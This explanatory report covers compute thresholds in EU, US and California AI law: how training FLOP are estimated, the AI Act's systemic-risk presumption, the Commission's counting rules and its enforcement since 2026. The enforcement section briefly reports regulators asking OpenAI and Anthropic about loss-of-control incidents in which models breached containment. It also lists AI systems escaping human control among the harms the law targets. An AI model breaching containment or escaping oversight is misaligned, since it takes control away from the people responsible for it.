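# Compute and cost thresholds in AI law: the EU AI Act, the 2023 US executive order and California SB 1047

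## What training compute is and how the three laws use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Three legal texts from 2023 and 2024 use it to identify the models most likely to be dangerous. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and later that summer the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which state senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February. Only the AI Act is in force. Each text sets a compute threshold, a number of operations above which a legal duty or presumption applies. SB 1047 combines this with a cost threshold, a sum of money spent on training.

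### Operations, speed and scale

Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for numbers with a decimal point. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of compute behind a model to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP per second would be the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse because many papers write "FLOPs" for both.

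*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip common in AI training, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second in a number format usual for that work. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. By the same arithmetic, a single chip would need about ten years to reach 10^23 operations, a thousand years to reach 10^25 and ten thousand to reach 10^26. Developers reach these totals in months by running thousands of chips at once.

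The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the main American thresholds were ten times higher, at 10^26. A lower figure, 10^23, is a thousandth of the main American one and has two lesser roles. The executive order applied it to models trained mainly on biological sequences. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, treats it as one sign that a model is "general-purpose", meaning that it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks.

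*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts the training compute of the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP and that of Google's PaLM, from 2022, at 2.5 × 10^24. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. As a result, small models now use compute on the order of 10^23 FLOP, as a leading model did in 2020. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates that Meta's Llama-3.2-3B took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That model has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

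### Pre-training, post-training and use

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, and most of the operations have traditionally gone into the first stage, pre-training. The developer feeds the model a huge body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and software repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token. For Llama 3.1 405B, this stage used 15.6 trillion tokens, at first in passages of about 8,000 tokens, according to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A later phase extended the passages to 128,000 tokens.

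After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is any training the developer does after that. Meta did several rounds, each consisting of fine-tuning on example answers and then training on human preferences between answers, and used them to improve coding and add tool use. Post-training took much less compute than pre-training. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in the usual case and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Their paper predates OpenAI's o1 and the other models that developers train at length to reason step by step, so the share may well be higher now.

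The last stage is use, which engineers call inference. A single answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but a popular service may answer hundreds of millions of people. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the total can, over time, exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. None of the three thresholds counts this compute. Published figures for training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the AI Act adds up the operations from all activities meant to improve a model before release.

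### Estimating compute from the model's design

Nobody counts the operations one by one. Developers estimate them, and there are two common ways to do it. One needs only the size of the model and the amount of training text. It goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. First the model makes a prediction, in the forward pass. Nearly all the work here consists of multiplying each parameter by an input value and adding the product to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Then the software compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and traces the error back through the network's layers, in the backward pass. This requires two calculations for each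 layer. One works out how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed, which the software uses to adjust them. The other works out how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the software passes back to the preceding layer. Like the forward pass, each calculation takes about two operations per parameter, so the backward pass adds four, for a total of six.

Some parameters take fewer than the usual six operations per token. The first layer has no layer beneath it, so its backward pass skips the second calculation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that this layer's backward pass takes no more operations than its forward pass. Developers also sometimes freeze part of a model and train the rest. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research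 Centre, notes that a frozen parameter takes four operations per token because there is no need to calculate how to adjust it.

For mixture-of-experts models, which include many current models, the formula should count only active parameters, the ones used to process a given token. A dense model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token bypasses require no computation for that token. Both *UberWeb* and Erben and colleagues count active parameters. The European Commission's version of the formula refers to total parameters, but the guidelines offer it only for dense models, where the two numbers are the same. The choice can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, 40 billion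 of them active, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. With active parameters, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Mistakenly using all 400 billion would give 3.6 × 10^25, which is well above it.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10^25, which agrees with Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25. It leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in the passage, and that compute grows with the length of the passage. Erben and colleagues report a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% higher.

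A fuller formula in Kaplan and colleagues shows where the difference comes from. With Llama's dimensions, attention adds about 4% to the compute per token in a passage of 8,000 tokens and about 67% in a passage of 131,000. Only about 5% of the training used the very long passages, so the average addition is about 7%. By either formula, the model is above the EU threshold and below the American ones. The simple formula would be less accurate if developers started doing most of their training on very long texts.

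### Estimating compute from the chips

The other method ignores the design of the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a fraction of their peak speed. It is well below 100% because chips sit idle while data moves through their memory or while they wait for a calculation they depend on to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the methods behind its database, gives 30 to 50% for large runs.

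The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an image generator with 1 billion parameters, trained using 200,000 A100 GPU-hours. If each GPU has a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and runs at 50% utilisation, the training compute is 200,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 3 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.5, or roughly 10^23 FLOP.

One can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how long Llama 3.1 405B took to train. For the main part of pre-training, Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 400 trillion operations per second. This is a utilisation of 41%, based on Nvidia's peak figure of 989 trillion. Together the chips performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second, so 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take 67 days without a break. This is plausible, since Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a frontier training run at two to four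 months. The peak figure has to match the number format used in training. The same chip reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second in a coarser 8-bit format, so an analyst who uses the wrong peak will be off by a factor of two.

The better method depends on who is making the estimate. A developer can apply the design formula before training begins, but outsiders often cannot, because companies tend to keep parameter counts and the size of their training data secret. Using the chip formula requires disclosing less about the model, and the formula covers unusual training methods without adjustment. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also use it for a rough check. Its weakness is that it counts all the chips' work together. Erben and colleagues still prefer it for regulators. They cite earlier work that found the two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two, even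 when the analyst had to guess some of the inputs.

Estimates get much less accurate when a developer discloses almost nothing. Epoch AI labels such cases "speculative" and gives GPT-4 as an example. The 90% range around a speculative estimate runs from 31 times lower to 31 times higher, which is wider than the tenfold gap between the EU threshold and the American ones. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether a closed model exceeds a given threshold. The developer is in a far better position to know, because it pays for the chips and keeps records of their use.

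### Compute as a proxy, and the three thresholds

A proxy is a quantity that people measure because they think it tracks another one that they cannot measure directly. For example, many countries require companies above a certain size to have an outside auditor check their accounts, because false accounts could harm lenders, suppliers and staff. Officials cannot measure that harm in advance, but they can count employees. A legal threshold then determines whether the requirement applies. If the threshold is 50 employees, a company with 51 must have an audit and a company with 49 is exempt, though the two hardly differ. A company that exceeds the threshold has done nothing wrong but takes on the duty to be audited.

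Compute thresholds use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. Lawmakers are concerned with whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. That is hard to establish before the model exists, but the developer can calculate the training compute from the plans. The case for the proxy starts from Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. How far this applies to dangerous abilities is disputed, and Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds as a first filter, still call compute an "imperfect proxy". None of the three texts forbids training a model above its threshold.

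The three laws differ in how their thresholds take effect. Under the AI Act, exceeding the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk that can spread through everything built on the model. The presumption stands unless the company shows otherwise. The executive order and SB 1047 attached their duties directly to the thresholds.

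| Law | Number | Unit | Legal effect | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Floating-point operations, added up across training | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity | In force; these duties apply since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
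| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 (more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Integer or floating-point operations | The developer had to report to the federal government on its training plans, its protection of the model's parameters and its safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 and more than $100 million | Integer or floating-point operations; US dollars spent on training | The developer would have had to keep a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down and undergo yearly outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |

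## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and the presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Models usually enter this category by exceeding 10^25 operations in training, but the legal definition is based on what a model can do. The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name, whether or not it charges.

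The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and added new bans. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, lists the obligations for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 56 among the parts that did not change.

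### Three linked definitions

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of tasks competently, and can be built into other developers' products. How the provider sells it makes no difference. The definition excludes models that a developer is still using for research or prototyping before release. The European Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb that starts at 10^23 operations.

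A model has high-impact capabilities if it equals or surpasses the most advanced models, so the standard is relative. The definition lists no dangerous skills, and a model does not need to have any. If the most advanced models could do nothing riskier than translate text, a model that equalled them would still have high-impact capabilities.

Systemic risk is a risk specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it harms, or could foreseeably harm, public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. For example, if a model gives dangerous advice, thousands of apps that run on it may give the same advice. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act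 rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, models that escape human control, and incidents involving nuclear, chemical or biological material.

Under these definitions, a model that lags behind the leaders does not pose systemic risk, however much harm it could do, because systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Article 3 also gives no date for the comparison with the leading models. On a literal reading, a model could therefore drop out of the category because competitors had released better ones, even though it was as dangerous as before. The compute threshold, by contrast, stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it, however far the leading models advance.

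### From training run to classification

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, without anyone having to test it.

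Under Article 52, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition or the day it becomes known that it will. A developer can calculate training compute from its plans, so the deadline may fall before training ends, or even before it begins. The notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition.

A provider that disagrees can submit counter-arguments with its notification. It must demonstrate that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". According to a European Commission Q&A page, the provider can show either that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models or that the model poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Capability is the more natural ground, since that is what Article 51 presumes. *European Commission publishes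 guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a legal commentary, also describes the rebuttal as an argument about the model's capabilities.

The burden of proof lies with the provider. The Commission must reject the provider's arguments if it has neither substantiated them sufficiently nor shown that the model poses no systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. According to the Commission's questions and answers, the extra duties apply until the provider learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the threshold, so any failure to comply while the provider waited was a breach.

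The Commission can also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. No minimum amount of compute applies here. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that a provider should have notified, it can designate that model too. When it designates a model as equivalent to the most advanced ones, it must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs ahead of the Act's articles, and a separate European Commission question-and-answer document also describe them. The criteria are:

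- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- the training compute, measured in operations or inferred from other figures such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images
- evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use
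- its reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it
- the number of registered end users

A developer's spending has a small role in the EU rules, as evidence of how much compute it used. No amount in euros triggers a duty, whereas SB 1047 had a threshold in dollars. The number of users matters because the Commission can designate a model for its impact as well as its capabilities. A popular model somewhat less capable than the leading ones could qualify that way, which partly closes the gap in the definitions. The annex sets no weights for its criteria and no minimum score, so the Commission has wide discretion.

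A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, and if the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives no equivalent right to a provider above the threshold whose counter-arguments have failed, even though that provider's model will also fall behind the leading models.

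The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 51 also requires it to amend the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do so by delegated act, a rule the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law and that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission could therefore raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as some have proposed, without a new AI Act.

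### Where the number came from

Lawmakers published little reasoning for setting the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. In Recital 111, they call training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", based on the state of the art when the Act entered into force. They describe the threshold as "initial" and say the Commission should adjust it for better algorithms and more efficient hardware and supplement it with benchmarks. They also say any threshold should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. This supports having a compute threshold but doesn't explain why lawmakers chose 10^25 rather than 3 × 10^24 or 10^26.

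The 10^25 FLOP threshold falls between the training compute of Google's PaLM, a leading model of 2022 that used a quarter of that amount, and Llama 3.1 405B, which used nearly four times the threshold in 2024. That position fits a definition based on the most advanced models. If lawmakers chose the threshold for that reason, which is only an inference from these figures, they set it by looking at which models were largest and not by finding a level of compute at which dangerous abilities appear.

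After the Act had passed, the Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated a pool of experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to work out how to identify general-purpose models and decide when they might pose systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) lists six reports from this work, including the one by Erben and colleagues on compute thresholds. The work informed the Commission's guidelines, which interpret the threshold but cannot change it.

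### Duties and fines

Article 55 places four main duties on the provider of a model classified as having systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, and it must protect the model and the hardware behind it from theft and attack. It must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. Serious incidents, as the Act defines them, include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

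These duties come on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are normally exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, but they lose this exemption if the model has systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The provider of an older model such as Llama 3.1 405B therefore does not have to meet the duties yet, even though the model is well above the threshold.

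Under Article 55, a provider can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised European standard. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the code. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A provider that refuses to sign has more to prove, and its model remains in the systemic-risk category.

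Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading answers to a request for information, failing to take a measure the Commission has requested, or withholding access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

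The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. A provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. For an evaluation, the Commission can request access to the source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. With this access, the Commission could measure a model's capabilities directly, though the compute presumption means it does not have to do so for every large model.

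### Three test cases

If a company trains a chatbot with 2 × 10^25 operations, the model is above the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties even if it believes the model poses no systemic risk. It may still have a good case for an exception. The model took about half as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B did in 2024, and if it is released in late 2026, it may well be far less capable than the leading models. The company would need benchmark results to show this, not just the compute figure, because better training methods get more out of the same compute.

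It is less clear how readily the Commission would accept rebuttals. The word "exceptionally" suggests that lawmakers expected few to succeed. But if having high-impact capabilities means matching the most advanced models, more and more models above 10^25 will lack them as the most advanced models improve. The Commission would then have to accept rebuttals routinely or read the definition less literally. Arguing that a model has few customers looks weaker than arguing that it lacks the capabilities, because customer numbers concern the company's business rather than the model's characteristics.

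A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold, is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities, even if it matches the best models on benchmarks. Under the wording of Articles 51 and 52, its provider must still notify the Commission, because the duty depends on high-impact capabilities and the model has them. The Commission's summary of Article 52 describes the duty this way, but its questions and answers mention only the compute threshold when they explain when to notify. A provider that wants to avoid the extra duties has a reason to prefer the reading based only on compute.

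In practice, the Commission might have to find the model itself before it could designate it. It could learn of the model from published test results, a panel alert, a complaint by a company that builds on the model, or a whistleblower. It would then have to justify the designation using the Annex XIII criteria, whereas above the threshold the provider has to justify an exception. By then the model could already be in wide use. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full capabilities better only after its release.

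The last case is a very large model with a narrow use, such as a language model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that a company sells only for checking contracts. If the model can also write software and answer chemistry questions, it is still general-purpose, because the definition applies regardless of how a provider puts the model on the market. The presumption therefore applies. To rebut it, the company would have to show that the model itself is limited, and selling it for only one use would not be enough.

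A model that can do only one kind of task would lack the generality that the definition requires, so the 10^25 presumption would not apply to it. Examples would include a model trained with the same amount of compute that only forecasts the weather, and a large model that works only with DNA sequences, even if someone could misuse the DNA model to design a pathogen. The US executive order had a separate, lower threshold for biological models, but Article 51 has none.

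### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began to apply. On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to the legal news site Mondaq. One set concerned safety and security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

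The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. The duty to publish these summaries applies to general-purpose models both above and below 10^25 FLOP. The requests are legally binding but are a preliminary step. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

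The scientific panel's 60 members took up their posts in June 2026. After a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. On 23 November, the panel met in Brussels to plan its work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account of the meeting does not mention a qualified alert or the compute threshold.

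The AI Office has limited staff for finding capable models that no provider has reported. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 people, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its new powers early, argued that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would probably be the best use of a small staff, but a lesser-known developer with a capable model below the threshold could then go unnoticed for longer.

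As of late November 2026, there is no public record that the Commission has designated a model below the threshold, accepted a provider's rebuttal, published the list of models with systemic risk or proposed a delegated act to change the threshold. The lack of a recorded rebuttal is only weak evidence that none has been accepted, since Article 52 does not require the Commission to announce these decisions. The missing list is more significant, because the Commission is legally required to publish it and almost 16 months have passed since the rules began to apply. Without the list, outsiders have to use rough compute estimates to work out which models are probably in the category.

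## Which computation counts towards the EU threshold

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the Act does not define the phrase. Recital 111 describes it as covering activities and methods meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The phrase was easier to apply when developers used nearly all their computation in one pre-training run. Developers now also use models to write training data for other models and combine models that they trained separately. Many run long rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is rewarded when it succeeds. The same model can be above or below the threshold depending on which of these operations count.

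The European Commission published its interpretation in July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that counts computation differently risks a dispute.

### What the Commission counts

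As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes every operation that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all count. An 8-bit operation counts the same as one in a more precise number format.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model has generated. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the compute for the forward passes that produced it, including those for material the provider later discards. For example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because providers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data.

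The rule on discarded data can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A second model, with 400 billion active parameters, generated ten trillion tokens, and the developer kept one trillion of them for the training data. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter, so generating all ten trillion took 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. If only the tokens the developer kept counted, the total would be 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

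The guidelines leave out:

- tests that do not improve the model, such as evaluations and adversarial testing
- exploratory research and failed data experiments that help only by teaching the developer's staff something
- the training of the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning
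- intermediate results that the chips calculate a second time to save memory

The exclusion for distillation is probably the most important. If a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model and 3 × 10^24 to train a smaller model distilled from it, the parent's training adds nothing to the smaller model's total, but the parent's forward passes do count if they produced private training data. The smaller model can still be well below the threshold, even though much of its ability comes from a model far above it.

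Training after release also counts if the same provider does it. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, and expects the provider to keep monitoring the total compute. A company that releases a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later updates it with another 3 × 10^24 would therefore cross the threshold. The Commission's reading is broader than Recital 111, which refers only to activities before deployment, so a provider might challenge it.

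A provider can use any estimation method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. It must document its assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25. The margin is still fairly strict, since Erben and colleagues found that estimates based on chips and estimates based on model design differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A developer with full records should, however, be more accurate than an outsider using published figures.

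### How the external study would count

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend including computation by default. They would count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs specific to the model's current state. A developer unsure about a technique would exclude it if it does neither. Smaller operations totalling less than 20% of the computation would not need detailed tracking unless the regulator asked for it.

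Erben and colleagues use the Go program AlphaGo Zero as their example of self-play, in which a system generates its own training material by playing against itself. For each move, the program used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search through possible continuations, more than 500 times the roughly 10^11 used to train on the result. Counting only the parameter updates would miss almost all the compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because the positions it produced suited the program at that point in its training and would have been much less useful for training a different one. The Commission's general rule would also count the search, since it contributed to the program's ability. The question matters for language models too, because developers have started using similar methods to train them.

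Auxiliary models are harder to classify. The study considers Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and compares its probabilities with those of a frozen earlier copy. Erben and colleagues would count the frozen copy's forward passes, because their results are useful only for this model. They would not count the work of the outside models that wrote and graded the answers, because other developers could reuse those answers. The choice makes little difference to Tülu's total, because the final training and the frozen copy's calculations together took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 80,000 times less than the original model's training. This small amount of post-training still raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

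The study recommends two rules for merged models. If a developer trains several specialised versions of one base model and merges them, the base model's compute would count once, and the compute used for each version's extra training would be added. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of existing models, only the compute used to train the largest one would count. A mixture of ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP, because combining them mostly draws on abilities they already had. The Commission's guidelines include the compute behind all the combined parameters, which suggests a total of 10^26 FLOP. The study's approach may track capability better, but the Commission's is closer to the ordinary meaning of "cumulative".

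Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission most clearly about synthetic data. They would exclude the compute used to generate any data that could also train other models. They argue that auditors would struggle to identify such data, and that the same rule should apply to developers who generate it and those who buy it. In the earlier example, their method would give 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.16 × 10^25. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation, which left the Commission little room to exclude it altogether. The Commission's rule follows the Act more closely but is harder to apply. A company that buys private synthetic data may not know how much the seller discarded, and would have to approximate.

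| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Counts unless the data is public | Does not count |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
| Running the parent model to produce training signals specific to the smaller model | Counts under the general rule | Counts |
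| Building a mixture-of-experts model from existing models | All the models count | Only the largest model counts |
| Failed experiments | Do not count | Do not count |

Whichever definition a regulator chooses, it gives developers some incentive to favour training methods that the definition leaves out.

### The lower figure of 10^23 FLOP

The European Commission's guidelines also use compute to identify general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. However, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still qualifies if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

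For this purpose, the count is narrower and includes only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so generating synthetic data does not count. A developer may therefore need two totals for the same model, one to compare with 10^23 and another with 10^25.

The Commission based the figure on Recital 98, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The consultation draft had set the figure at 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft with the final text by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explains in a footnote that several of its original reference models had taken less than 10^23 FLOP to train, but that it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

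The final guidelines use eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Their training compute ranges from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model with the most parameters took the least compute, because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest model took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. These differences illustrate why the European Commission prefers compute to a parameter count.

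### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that businesses making only small changes should not have to take on all of a provider's duties.

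The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about ten times as many operations as training one with 10 billion parameters on the same data. A fixed threshold would cover modest changes to large models but exclude extensive changes to small ones.

Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The firm becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of that compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Using 10^24 FLOP would not make it the provider, but using 2 × 10^25 would. In the second case, because the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the firm must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. If the original had been an ordinary general-purpose model, the firm would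 have needed to document only its own changes and the data it had added.

If a firm does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. Neither result in the example changes. But a firm that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be below the real limit of 1.3 × 10^25 and above the substitute, so it would be the provider only because it did not know the original developer's figure.

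The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it may be unclear which of them is modifying it. The European Commission decides this case by case and considers who controls the model's parameters.

The rule measures how much compute a modification used, which is an unreliable guide to how much the model changed. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 20% of its training compute for post-training and gained disproportionately from it. That is about 25% of the compute used for pre-training. An outside firm that made the same improvement to another company's model would fall below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the threshold is only an indicator. It acknowledges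 that few modifications may currently reach one third and describes the rule as mainly a preparation for larger ones.

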